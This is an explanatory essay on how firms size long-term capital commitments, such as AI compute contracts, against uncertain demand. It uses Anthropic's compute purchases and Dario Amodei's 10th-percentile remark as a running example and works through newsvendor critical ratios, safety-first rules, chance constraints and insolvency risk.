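# Planning capital commitments for the low end of a demand forecast

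## Committing capital before demand is known

Firms in many industries have to pay for capacity before they know how much of it customers will want. A power station, a toll road or a data centre takes years to build, and the buyer usually owes most of the price even if the customers don't arrive. A cautious firm can limit the danger by committing to no more than it could still pay for if demand came in near the low end of the expected range. The low end is often the 10th percentile, the level that demand should fall below one time in ten. Lenders to wind and solar farms apply a version of this test. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described its purchases of computing capacity in similar terms.

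At the New York Times's DealBook Summit, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described a "real dilemma" between the need for costly data centres and uncertainty about how quickly AI's economic value will grow, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). The newsletter Sources reported the figures in *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year for three years and was heading for $8 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025, but Amodei did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. Because data centres take one to two years to build, Anthropic already had to decide how much computing capacity it would need in 2027. It would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little and might go bankrupt if it bought too much. Amodei wanted to buy an amount that Anthropic could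 be confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario", though he conceded that some risk of a worse outcome always remains.

### Lead time, irreversibility and forecasts

Lead time, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it, would matter much less if firms could hand the capacity back, but often they cannot. Anthropic rents most of its compute from cloud companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of the money no matter how little compute it uses, while its own customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Here, a payment that a firm owes wholly or mostly regardless of demand counts as a capital commitment, even if an accountant would call it rent.

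Some capital commitments are easier to reverse than others. By November 2026 Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An earlier version of the same stock-market filing gave the total as $895.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about $213.8 billion of that earlier total carried termination rights or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing. Roughly three-quarters of the total had no such rights or conditions.

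In February 2026 Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why a forecasting error is dangerous when a firm must commit to purchases long in advance. Anthropic began that year with about $10 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year). Another two years of tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A firm that believed that forecast could order $1 trillion a year of compute on contracts of about five years, committing itself to $5 trillion in all. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save the firm. Fivefold growth a year would produce $250 billion, enough to cover only a quarter of the annual bill.

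A firm in that position needs its forecasters to provide a probability distribution, not just a best guess. A distribution gives a range of possible demands, with a probability attached to each part of the range. If the forecast is right, demand has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below the 50th (the median) and a 90% chance of falling below the 90th. If the forecasters are overconfident, demand will fall below their "10th percentile" more than one time in ten. Amodei calls the distribution the "cone of uncertainty". The cone widens the further ahead one looks, so a longer lead time tends to push the low percentile further below the median.

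In energy finance, analysts who assess a wind farm or an oilfield use P90 for the output that the project has a 90% chance of exceeding, so their P90 is the 10th percentile and their P10 is the optimistic figure. People who estimate construction costs often use P90 the opposite way, for a cost that the project has a 90% chance of staying under. Readers therefore need to know which convention an author follows to interpret a P90. An ordinal such as "10th percentile" always counts up from the lowest value.

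When the capacity comes into use, the firm will face either a shortage, in which it loses sales and perhaps customers, or excess capacity, which it has paid for but does not need. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic accepts some risk of both. Because AI companies buy data centres ahead of time, he argued, they make a profit in years when they underestimated demand and a loss in years when they overestimated it.

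### A loss is not insolvency

A firm can survive that kind of loss if it can still pay its bills. A year is unprofitable when the firm's costs exceed its revenue, whereas the firm becomes insolvent when it cannot pay what falls due. (The law in many countries also treats a firm as insolvent when its debts exceed its assets, but a firm asking whether it could pay for its data centres is concerned with the first kind of insolvency.) A profitable firm can also run out of money if it has to pay its suppliers in January and its customers don't pay until June.

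A cash buffer, made up of cash in hand and financing already promised, keeps a loss from turning into insolvency. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. It kept paying its suppliers, although its first operating profit came only in the second quarter of 2026. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that at the end of that quarter the company held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

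Financing that a firm only hopes to raise is a much weaker protection. Amodei told Patel that AI companies with no revenue could not raise money or sign further compute deals. The same is true to a lesser degree of a firm whose revenue is lower than expected, because investors may lose interest in the same year that it needs them.

### Two meanings of planning for the 10th percentile

A firm that says it plans for the 10th percentile of demand might mean that it could still pay its bills if demand came in that low. This concerns its *solvency percentile*, the percentile of demand at which it can only just pay what it has committed to. The firm might instead mean that it has bought only enough capacity to serve that much demand, in which case it expects to turn customers away nine times in ten. This concerns its *capacity percentile*, the percentile of demand at which its capacity is full.

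Amodei meant the first, although short quotations of his remark leave this unclear. Sources reports that he wanted to be confident in the 10th percentile scenario, but not what he wanted to be confident of. The technology site The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, settles the question by quoting him as saying that in that scenario "we think we can pay for it". This makes the 10th percentile an upper limit on Anthropic's solvency percentile. If the company could pay with something to spare at that level, its solvency percentile was lower still, which would fit his further comment that the company would be okay "in almost all worlds".

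We can't tell from the remark how much demand Anthropic could serve. Two months later Amodei told Patel that the company had bought enough capacity to capture "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough for another full tenfold rise. If so, its capacity percentile was well above the middle of its forecast, while its solvency percentile was near the bottom. Simple arithmetic shows that the two are compatible.

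### A running example

Take a firm that must decide today how much compute to pay for next year. Its forecast of next year's demand, measured as the revenue it could earn if it never ran short of compute, has a 10th percentile of $20 billion and a 90th percentile of $50 billion. The distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of demand follows the familiar bell curve, so that demand is as likely to be less than half the median as it is to be more than double it. Those two percentiles fix everything else about the curve:

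- The median is the square root of 20 × 50, or about $31.6 billion.
- The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(50/20) ÷ (2 × 1.2816), or about 0.357, where 1.2816 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 90th percentile.

Each dollar of compute can serve up to two dollars of revenue. The firm owes the whole compute bill whatever happens, and to begin with it has no other costs and no cash buffer.

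These are the example's assumptions, not Amodei's. He mentioned $20 billion and $50 billion but gave no probabilities for them and named no distribution. Both figures were also for 2026, whereas he was deciding on compute for 2027. The example reduces the decision to one commitment and one year.

A firm that commits *K* to compute and faces demand *D* earns the smaller of *D* and 2*K*. It can pay for its commitment as long as *D* is at least *K*, and it reaches full capacity when *D* reaches 2*K*. If it wants to just be able to pay at the 10th percentile of demand, it can commit to $20 billion of compute, which can serve $40 billion of revenue. In this forecast, $40 billion is the 74th percentile, so a firm that has planned for the 10th percentile in Amodei's sense will run short of capacity only about one time in four.

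If demand is at the median, this firm uses $15.8 billion of its compute, leaves about a fifth of it idle, and still makes a profit of $11.6 billion for the year. If demand is $50 billion, it serves $40 billion, makes a profit of $20 billion and turns away $10 billion of business. If demand is $16 billion, it loses $4 billion and is insolvent unless it has a buffer. Demand is between $20 billion and $40 billion in about 64% of cases, and in all of them the firm has more compute than it needs and can pay for it.

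A firm that interpreted the rule the other way, and bought only enough compute to serve the 10th percentile of demand, would commit $10 billion. It would be almost impossible to bankrupt, but it would turn away $11.6 billion of sales if demand reached the median.

| Commitment | Can only just pay at demand of | Solvency percentile | Full at demand of | Capacity percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $10bn | below 0.1 | $20bn | 10 |
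| $15.8bn | $15.8bn | 3 | $31.6bn | 50 |
| $20bn | $20bn | 10 | $40bn | 74 |
| $25bn | $25bn | 26 | $50bn | 90 |
| $31.6bn | $31.6bn | 50 | $63.2bn | 97 |

The distance between the two percentiles depends on how much revenue a dollar of compute can serve. If that figure is *m*, the two levels of demand differ by a factor of *m* and lie ln(*m*)/0.357 standard deviations apart on the bell curve of log demand. For *m* = 2, that is 1.94 standard deviations. A firm with thinner margins, where a dollar of compute served only $1.20 of revenue, could also commit to $20 billion and just survive demand at the 10th percentile, but its compute would be fully used at the 22nd. This is what Amodei meant when he said, as reported by Sources, that his margins determine how much buffer there is in the cone.

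Two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute is a realistic round number, but the ratio isn't stable. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue the next quarter, up from 48 cents, according to Cape Fear Advisors. With the $20 billion commitment, the capacity percentile would be about 78 at the earlier ratio and about 60 at the later one.

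The assumption is also imprecise because those ratios measure what Anthropic earned from its compute rather than the most it could have earned. AI companies use much of their compute to develop new models. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Amodei told Patel that when demand exceeds the forecast, "research gets squeezed" and customers get the machines. A real AI company can therefore serve some extra demand by diverting compute from research, though its later models will be weaker. The example leaves out this option and treats capacity as a fixed limit.

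Cash and other costs change the solvency percentile but not the capacity percentile. If the firm that has committed to $20 billion has $5 billion in cash, it can survive on revenue of $15 billion, about the 2nd percentile. If it has no cash and must also pay $5 billion in salaries, it needs revenue of $25 billion and has about a one in four chance of failing.

The amount a firm can commit also depends on how wide the forecast is. A longer lead time might move the 10th and 90th percentiles to $10 billion and $100 billion while the median stays at $31.6 billion. A firm that must be able to pay at the 10th percentile could then commit to only $10 billion, and its capacity would be full at roughly the 30th percentile of demand instead of the 74th. The same rule left plenty of room for growth under the narrower forecast, but under this one the firm would turn customers away more often than not.

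The lognormal shape is the least trustworthy assumption. Two percentiles don't determine how bad the worst tenth of outcomes might be, so the estimate there depends on the shape of the curve. The lognormal curve gives demand less than one chance in a thousand of falling below $10 billion, roughly Anthropic's revenue when Amodei spoke. A new competitor or a price war could make a year without growth much more likely than that.

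## The percentile that maximises expected profit

A firm that could survive any loss would have no particular reason to care about the 10th percentile. It would commit whatever amount earned the most on average. Economists call finding that amount the newsvendor problem, after a newsvendor who buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The newsvendor loses sales if he buys too few, and any papers left over are worthless by the evening.

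Banks have the same problem with cash. Edgeworth's *The mathematical theory of banking* (1888) worked out how much a bank should keep in reserve to meet withdrawals it cannot predict. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) gave the problem its modern form, for any organisation that must stock up before it knows what it will need. According to *Rules of Action* (Klein, 2007), Pierre Massé had developed similar mathematics in France in 1944, but Arrow's group had not seen it.

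The same reasoning applies to capacity. *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging* (Van Mieghem, 2003), a review of research on how much plant and equipment to buy, noted that stock and capacity do not essentially differ over a single period. A company cannot save this year's unused server time for next year, just as the vendor cannot sell today's paper tomorrow.

### What one more unit is worth

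Suppose a firm already has some capacity and is considering one more unit. If demand turns out to be higher than its existing capacity, the extra unit serves a customer and the firm gains *G*, the value of the sale minus the cost of the unit. If demand turns out to be lower, the unit sits idle and the firm loses *L*, the cost of the unit minus anything it can recover. Let *p* be the probability that demand falls below the existing capacity. On average, the extra unit is worth

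(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

The first units will almost certainly find customers, so *p* is close to zero and the sum is positive. As the firm adds capacity, *p* rises and each further unit is worth less than the one before. The firm should stop when the next unit is worth nothing, which happens when

*p* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

This fraction is the critical ratio, and it gives the percentile of demand that capacity should cover. If a missing unit costs as much as a surplus one, the ratio is one half and the firm should build for median demand. If a missing unit costs three times as much, it should build for the 75th percentile. (People in laboratory experiments often choose something else.)

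Arrow and colleagues reached the same condition with calculus. If there are no bulk discounts and the harm from running out is proportional to the shortfall, the buyer should add stock until the cost of one more unit equals the probability of needing it times its value when needed.

Van Mieghem applied the method to a disk-drive maker that must build its assembly and testing lines before it knows which of two drives will sell better. In the most favourable scenario for the faster drive, which has a probability of one in four, customers want 450,000 units. The most profitable plan has capacity for only 350,000. To sell one more, the company would need another $30 of assembly capacity and $80 of testing capacity. The drive would earn $400, but only one time in four, so the company would spend $110 to make $100 on average.

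Many firms set capacity less systematically. Harrison and Van Mieghem (1999) described production planners proposing capacity as if the sales forecast were certain, and senior managers then adjusting the proposal to allow for the risk that the forecast is wrong. The managers can use the critical ratio to work out how large the adjustment should be.

### The running example

In the running example, each dollar of compute can serve up to two dollars of revenue. If the firm is a dollar short of compute, it loses $2 of sales but saves the $1 the compute would have cost, so the shortage costs it $1. A surplus dollar of compute also costs it $1. The critical ratio is therefore one half, so the firm should have enough capacity to serve median demand of $31.6 billion, which requires $15.8 billion of compute.

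The algebra gives the same answer. The firm chooses its commitment *K* to maximise the average value of min(*D*, 2*K*) − *K*, where *D* is demand and 2*K* is capacity. Another dollar of compute always costs $1 but brings in $2 only if *D* is above 2*K*. Average profit therefore rises at a rate of 2 × P(*D* > 2*K*) − 1, which reaches zero when demand is as likely to be above capacity as below it.

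Now suppose the firm has a margin of only 20%, so that a dollar of compute serves $1.25 of revenue. A missing dollar of compute costs it 25 cents of profit, while a surplus dollar still costs $1. The critical ratio is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. The firm should build for the 20th percentile of demand, $23.4 billion, and expect to run short four times in five. It should still spend $18.7 billion on compute, more than the firm with the higher margin, because each dollar of compute serves fewer customers.

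| Commitment | Average profit if $1 of compute serves $2 | Average profit if $1 of compute serves $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $9.7bn | $2.5bn |
| $15.8bn | **$12.1bn** | $3.7bn |
| $18.7bn | $11.6bn | **$3.9bn** |
| $20bn | $11.0bn | $3.8bn |
| $25bn | $7.7bn | $2.8bn |
| $31.6bn | $1.8bn | −$0.7bn |

If idle compute is worthless, the critical ratio equals the firm's margin when its capacity is fully used. Buying only enough capacity to serve the 10th percentile of demand therefore maximises expected profit only if that margin is 10%.

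Planning for the 10th percentile in Amodei's sense leads to a commitment of $20 billion, which is more than the most profitable amount at either margin. With this forecast, a firm that used the rule as an upper limit would therefore give up no profit. If it committed the full $20 billion, it would give up about $1.1 billion of average profit at the higher margin and very little at the lower one.

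This calculation should use the margin on the next dollar of compute, which may be far from the average margin. Anthropic's average compute costs would put the critical ratio at 0.52 for the second quarter of 2026 and 0.42 for the third, but those costs include compute for research. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, estimated that $10 spent on capacity for serving customers could generate $50 of revenue, which would make the critical ratio 0.8. He put the cost of a megawatt of compute at $10 million to $15 million, and at the top of that range, with the same revenue, the ratio would be 0.7. A firm with those economics should have enough capacity to meet demand in all but its strongest scenarios.

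### What moves the critical ratio

A firm that can resell or sublet its surplus compute loses less on each unneeded unit. If the firm in the example could recover half the cost, *L* would fall from $1 to 50 cents and the critical ratio would rise to two-thirds. It should then commit $18.4 billion instead of $15.8 billion. Van Mieghem observed that firms can very rarely reverse a capital investment without cost. The resale price may also be lowest when the firm most needs to sell, because a year of weak demand for AI could leave many companies trying to sublet the same kind of machines.

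Anthropic could also use any surplus for research, which already takes most of its compute. If each dollar of surplus compute produced research worth 80 cents, the critical ratio in the example would be 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83, and the firm should commit about $22.3 billion.

That probably overstates the case for buying more. A firm that can move machines from its researchers to customers also loses less in a shortage, because it gives up some research instead of a sale. Whether the firm should end up with more compute or less depends on the value of the marginal experiment, which is hard to know. The research also won't help pay that year's bill.

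Shortages cost more if disappointed customers never return. Arrow and colleagues sketched a model in which some of these customers leave the market, so demand in the next period falls in proportion to the orders the firm could not fill. Van Mieghem called this loss of goodwill "very hard to quantify" and described marketing managers who want enough capacity for every scenario because they believe a lost customer is lost for good. The formula gives a less extreme answer. If each dollar of business the firm turns away also costs it a dollar of later profit, a missing dollar of compute costs $3, and the firm should build for the 75th percentile of demand, which takes $20.1 billion of compute.

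That is almost exactly what the firm would commit if it spent up to its 10th-percentile limit. The match is a coincidence, but it illustrates a point that Arrow and colleagues made about earlier writers, who started by choosing a probability of not running out. Anyone who chooses such a probability implicitly puts a price on running out. If the firm chose its $20 billion commitment, with a capacity percentile of 74, to maximise profit, it must believe that a shortage costs nearly three times as much as a surplus of the same size.

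### Why electricity planners build for high peaks

For some buyers, the cost of a shortage is enormous. Arrow and colleagues gave the example of Richard III, who offered his kingdom for a horse. Electricity planners face a less extreme version of this problem. Large amounts of electricity are expensive to store, so a grid needs enough capacity for the highest demand of the year. If it has too little, some homes and factories lose power, which can cost them far more than they would have paid for the missing electricity. A spare power station costs only its upkeep and the money tied up in it.

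Suppose a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as an idle one. The critical ratio is 19 ÷ 20, so planners should build for the 95th percentile of peak demand, a peak that only one year in twenty would exceed. Under the same formula, an AI company with a 20% margin would build for a year of weak demand.

Still higher targets are justified only if shortages are very costly. Arrow and colleagues calculated that if demand follows a bell curve, a buyer should hold two standard deviations more than average demand when someone who needs a unit values it at 44 times its cost. This leaves a 2.3% chance of running out. Holding three standard deviations more, which leaves a 0.1% chance, requires a value of 740 times the cost. Van Mieghem noted that if the penalty for shortages is infinite, only peak demand matters.

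### Risk aversion

The critical ratio gives equal weight to a billion dollars lost and a billion gained, whereas a risk-averse firm gives more weight to the loss. Shareholders can spread their own money across many investments, so it isn't obvious that a company with many shareholders should be risk-averse. Van Mieghem gave several reasons why companies care about risk anyway. Bankruptcy and outside finance are expensive, and owners often give managers a personal stake in the firm, which makes the managers cautious.

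In the basic newsvendor problem, a risk-averse buyer orders less than the critical ratio implies, because the worst outcomes are those with unsold stock. *The Risk-Averse (and Prudent) Newsboy* (Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger, 1995) examines how such a buyer responds to changes in prices, costs and risk. Many of the effects can be positive or negative without restrictions on the buyer's preferences or the kind of risk.

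In the running example, risk aversion makes little difference. A firm that minded each dollar of loss as much as ten dollars of missed profit would reduce its commitment only from $15.8 billion to about $14.8 billion, because a $15.8 billion commitment already rarely loses money. *Risk Aversion in Inventory Management* (Chen, Sim and colleagues, 2007) also found, in its calculations, that small changes in risk aversion had relatively little effect on the best policy.

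The effect is much larger under the example's wider forecast of $10 billion to $100 billion. The firm that minds losses ten times as much would commit only $7.9 billion, while a risk-neutral firm would still commit $15.8 billion. This fits a theorem in *The risk averse and prudent newsboy* (2018) that, for one broad class of increases in the riskiness of demand, buyers reduce their orders if and only if they are risk-averse.

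A firm can lower its risk of a loss by giving up a little average profit. In the original forecast, committing $14 billion instead of $15.8 billion would reduce the firm's average profit by only 2% and cut its chance of a loss from 2.6% to 1.1%. Van Mieghem found a similar trade-off for the disk-drive maker, which could reduce the variance of its profit by an order of magnitude if it accepted a slightly lower average.

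Risk aversion can also lead a firm to buy more capacity. If a shortage would drive away customers for years, it may be among the worst things that could happen to the firm, and the firm might buy extra capacity to protect against it.

### An average over years the firm might not survive

In the standard model, the firm makes only one decision, so it can gain nothing by waiting. It then continues operating whatever happens. Large losses in a few outcomes matter only because they lower the average profit. Chen and colleagues noted that traditional inventory models provide no way to reduce the chance of a bad result. Van Mieghem pointed out that capacity models usually assume, often implicitly, that the firm can borrow freely or that the investment is small relative to the firm's value.

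Neither is a safe assumption for an AI company that has to sign contracts on the scale of its entire future revenue.

The two forecasts in the example have the same median, so the commitment that maximises expected profit is $15.8 billion in both. A firm with no cash buffer that commits this amount has about a 3% chance of being unable to pay under the narrower forecast and a 22% chance under the wider one.

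## How the chosen percentile sets the probability of insolvency

Both of those probabilities come from one short formula. Suppose a firm owes fixed payments *C* for the year, has a cash buffer *B* and has no other costs. It stays solvent if its revenue and its cash together come to at least *C*. Provided it has enough capacity to earn the difference, it becomes insolvent only when demand is below *C* − *B*. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that demand falls below *x*, then

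probability of insolvency = *F*(*C* − *B*).

Choosing a percentile therefore sets the probability of insolvency. A firm that can only just pay at the 10th percentile of demand has a 10% chance of being unable to pay, if its forecast is right. A firm can also start from the probability it is willing to accept. The most it can then commit is the matching percentile of demand plus its cash, so each extra dollar of cash supports one more dollar of commitment at the same risk.

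If the firm in the running example has no cash and commits $31.6 billion, the median of its forecast, its chance of insolvency is 50%. A buffer of $10 billion would cut that to about 14%.

| Commitment | Chance of insolvency with no cash | With $5bn in cash | With $10bn in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.8bn | 2.6% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| $20bn | 10% | 1.8% | below 0.1% |
| $25bn | 26% | 10% | 1.8% |
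| $31.6bn | 50% | 32% | 14% |
| $40bn | 74% | 61% | 44% |

The risk of insolvency rises quickly near the 10th percentile. With no cash, raising commitments from $20 billion to $21 billion adds about 2.6 percentage points. The smaller probabilities depend on the lognormal curve. A forecaster using a different curve could agree about the 10th percentile and still estimate 5% where the lognormal gives 1.8%.

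### The trillion-dollar example

In Amodei's example, the firm owes $1 trillion for the year and earns $800 billion. By the formula, it survives only with a buffer of at least $200 billion. That is as much as Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

The forecasting error behind this gap is small: revenue grows 8.9-fold a year for two years instead of tenfold.

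The firm is so fragile partly because it spends all of its expected revenue on compute. If a dollar of compute could serve two dollars of revenue, a firm that expected $1 trillion in revenue would need only $500 billion of compute, which it could easily pay for with $800 billion. But it would still fail if its forecast were further off, for example if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the $1 trillion arrived a year late and the firm had only $100 billion when payment was due.

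Amodei worried about that delay. Patel asked why a company that expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within a few years would not buy far more compute. Amodei answered that a firm with $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if such an AI came in mid-2028. Patel pointed out that a competitor might buy a trillion dollars' worth, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He preferred a commitment that could support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

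### Safety-first rules and chance constraints

Economists studied this kind of limit for investors, in what are called safety-first rules, long before AI companies needed it. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should name a disastrous level of wealth and hold the portfolio with the smallest probability of ending below it. In 1955 Lester Telser proposed setting the largest acceptable probability of disaster and choosing the portfolio with the highest average return within that limit. In 1963 Shinji Kataoka also fixed the probability, but chose the portfolio with the highest floor, the level that wealth would fall below only with that probability.

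They give very different answers in the running example, if insolvency is the disaster and 10% is the acceptable probability:

- Under Roy's rule the firm commits nothing, because a firm with no other costs can't fail if it owes nothing.
- Under Telser's rule it commits $15.8 billion. This is the amount that maximises expected profit, and its risk is already below 10%.
- Under Kataoka's rule it commits $10 billion. Nine times in ten it will make a profit of at least $10 billion, and no other commitment offers a higher floor.

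A firm that follows Kataoka's rule buys only enough capacity to serve the 10th percentile of demand. Amodei's remark matches the limit in Telser's rule, though he didn't say what Anthropic tries to maximise within that limit.

Roy's rule needs further conditions to be useful. In *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) stated it with a budget and a requirement that average final wealth be no lower than the disaster level. They found that an investor who drops this requirement may end up borrowing heavily to invest. Minimising the chance of disaster can thus lead to either extreme caution or a large gamble, and the same is true of firms already deep in debt.

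*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) developed a general method for planning over time under uncertainty. The planner lists conditions, called chance constraints, that must hold with at least a stated probability, and looks for the best plan that meets them. The idea began with work on scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, according to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Raike and colleagues, 1972). A heating oil company has to prepare for winter before it knows how cold the winter will be.

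For a firm with one payment to make, the constraint is that demand plus cash must cover the payment with a probability of at least 90%:

P(*D* + *B* ≥ *C*) ≥ 0.9.

Limiting the probability of insolvency to 10% is equivalent to requiring *C* ≤ *L* + *B*, where *L* is the 10th percentile of demand. The second version contains no probabilities, so a finance department can treat it like any other spending limit. Neither version distinguishes a firm that is a dollar short from one that is $10 billion short.

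### Comparing the limit with profit maximisation

A limit based on the 10th percentile sounds more cautious than maximising profit. Whether it is depends on how wide the forecast is.

Suppose again that each dollar of compute can serve two dollars of revenue and that the firm has no cash. The critical ratio is one half, so the commitment that maximises expected profit is half of median demand. The 10th-percentile limit is *L*. The limit is the more cautious of the two only if *L* is less than half the median. In a lognormal forecast the median is the square root of *L* × *H*, where *H* is the 90th percentile, so the condition is

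*L* < ½ √(*L* × *H*).

Squaring both sides and dividing by *L* gives 4*L* < *H*. The 10th-percentile limit is therefore the more cautious rule only if the 90th percentile is more than four times the 10th.

In the example, it is only two and a half times the 10th percentile. A firm that commits the full $20 billion the limit allows has a 10% chance of insolvency, compared with about 2.6% for a firm that considers only average profit and commits $15.8 billion.

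Under the wider forecast, with a 10th percentile of $10 billion and a 90th percentile of $100 billion, the limit does constrain the firm, which must reduce its commitment from $15.8 billion to $10 billion. Its average profit falls from about $8.7 billion to $7.7 billion, and its chance of insolvency falls from 22% to 10%.

The factor of four applies only to a firm that earns $2 of revenue for each dollar of compute. For the limit to become the more cautious rule, the 90th percentile would have to be about 3.7 times the 10th if a dollar of compute served $1.25 of revenue, and about seven times if it served $5. Firms with high margins need relatively little compute to serve their customers, so they can often maximise profit without coming near the limit.

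### What a failure probability implies about the cost of failing

A firm that maximises average profit counts its losses in a bad year but not the damage caused by insolvency, such as legal costs and the loss of all later profits. In *Capacity Investment Timing by Start-ups and Established Firms in New Markets*, Swinney, Cachon and Netessine (2011) modelled a firm that considers both as maximising its operating profit minus the cost of bankruptcy multiplied by its probability.

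In the running example, one more dollar of compute changes average profit by 1 − 2*F*(2*K*), where *K* is the commitment. It also raises the chance of insolvency at a rate *f*(*K*), the height of the forecast's probability curve at *K*. If insolvency costs the firm an extra amount *Z*, the firm should stop adding compute when

1 − 2*F*(2*K*) = *Z* × *f*(*K*).

This equation gives the cost of insolvency that would justify a firm's chosen limit. Under the wider forecast, a limit of $10 billion makes sense if insolvency would cost the firm about $20 billion on top of that year's loss. If the owners think the company's future is worth $200 billion, a 10% risk of insolvency is too high and they should commit less.

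Under the original forecast, even a very high cost of insolvency has little effect on the best commitment. A cost of $45 billion, more than a year's revenue at the median, would lower it only from $15.8 billion to $14 billion. Raising it to $20 billion would not be justified at any cost of insolvency, because both the average profit and the odds of survival fall beyond $15.8 billion.

### Repeated commitments

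A firm that takes a 10% risk of insolvency every year faces a much larger risk over time. If the years are independent and the firm carries no cash from one to the next, its chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of failure. Over ten years the chance of failure is 65%.

A firm that wanted to keep its five-year risk at 10% could accept a risk of only about 2.1% a year. If the original forecast applied every year, its annual limit would be $15.3 billion instead of $20 billion. It therefore matters whether a plan for the 10th percentile refers to a single year or to the life of the contracts.

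Any constant yearly risk of insolvency, however small, leads to failure eventually. Swinney and colleagues cited theoretical work from the 1990s which found that a firm prone to bankruptcy will fail with probability one if it maximises only expected profit over an unlimited future. They took this as a reason to doubt that start-ups should maximise expected profit.

In practice, demand is correlated from year to year. A company whose product disappoints customers this year will probably start next year with fewer of them. If demand came in at the same percentile of its forecast every year, a firm that survived the first year would survive them all, and its five-year risk would be 10%. If the correlation between any two years' log demand were one half, the risk would be about 29%. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one bad year but makes a bad year more likely to be followed by another,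 so a buffer large enough for the first may run out in the second.

Retained profits can greatly reduce the risk of insolvency in later years. Suppose the firm commits $20 billion every year, faces the same forecast each time and keeps all its profits as cash. If first-year demand is at the median, the firm enters the second year with $11.6 billion in cash and can survive that year on revenue of $8.4 billion. The firm's overall chance of failing within five years is about 11%, nearly all of it from the first year.

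This protection disappears if the firm commits its profits to more compute. A firm that raises its commitment each year to the 10th percentile plus all its cash takes a new 10% risk of insolvency each year, which brings its overall risk back to 41%. Fast-growing companies are close to this case even when they save, because profits earned on $10 billion of revenue cover only a small part of commitments sized for $100 billion.

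A firm can also borrow to get through a bad year, but it then owes more in the next one. If demand is $16 billion and the firm has committed $20 billion, it is $4 billion short. If a lender covers the gap at 10% interest, the firm must pay $24.4 billion the following year instead of $20 billion, and its chance of insolvency rises from 10% to 23%. Possani, Thomas and Archibald, in *Loans, ordering and shortage costs in start-ups*, included loans in a model of start-up manufacturers that try to survive for as long as possible. For such firms, how much to borrow and how much to order are closely linked decisions.

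### Firms that try to survive

The simplest way to model a firm that fears bankruptcy is to assume that it cares only about avoiding it. In 2002 Archibald and co-authors proposed that start-ups should maximise their probability of survival instead of their profit. Swinney and colleagues used the same objective for a start-up that must choose its capacity before it knows the size of a new market.

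Their start-up sells everything it can make, and the price falls as it sells more. If the market has size *A* and the firm has capacity *K*, the price is *A* − *K*. Each unit of capacity costs *c*, and the firm also owes a fixed debt *d* from its early research and set-up. It survives if

(*A* − *K* − *c*) × *K* ≥ *d*,

which means that the market must have a size of at least *K* + *c* + *d*/*K*. A firm with very little capacity can't earn enough to repay its debt, while a firm with a great deal drives down the price and has a large capacity bill. The market size it needs is lowest when *K* is the square root of *d*. The firm then survives with probability 1 − *F*(2√*d* + *c*), where *F* now describes the forecast of market size.

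With an average market size of 20, a unit cost of 1 and a debt of 10, this start-up would choose a capacity of about 3.2 and survive in any market larger than 7.3. A firm with the same debt that maximised expected profit would choose 9.5 and need a market larger than about 11.6 to survive.

Greater debt makes the start-up choose a larger capacity. If it owed 100, it would choose a capacity of 10, more than the profit-maximising firm, because it could survive only in a strong market and might as well have the capacity to take advantage of one. Swinney and colleagues described such a start-up as averse to bankruptcy, which is different from being averse to risk.

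The same thing happens in the running example if the firm has other bills to pay. Suppose it has no cash and owes $20 billion for salaries and old debts as well as its compute bill. To survive, it must buy at least $20 billion of compute, because with less it can't earn enough to cover its total bills. Its best chance of survival is 26%. With the seemingly safer commitment of $15.8 billion, it could earn at most $31.6 billion against bills of $35.8 billion, so it would certainly fail. If its other bills were only $5 billion, it would maximise its chance of survival by committing $5 billion.

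Archibald, Possani and Thomas (2015), in *Managing inventory and production capacity in start-up firms*, studied a real manufacturer that was struggling to keep up with demand but thought expansion too risky. It built an imported component into cabinets made to order. Weekly demand tended to be either very low or close to ten units. Each sale brought in 6 monetary units above the cost of the component, and each unit of capacity cost 3 a week, so the critical ratio was one half, as in the running example. A capacity of ten units maximised profit.

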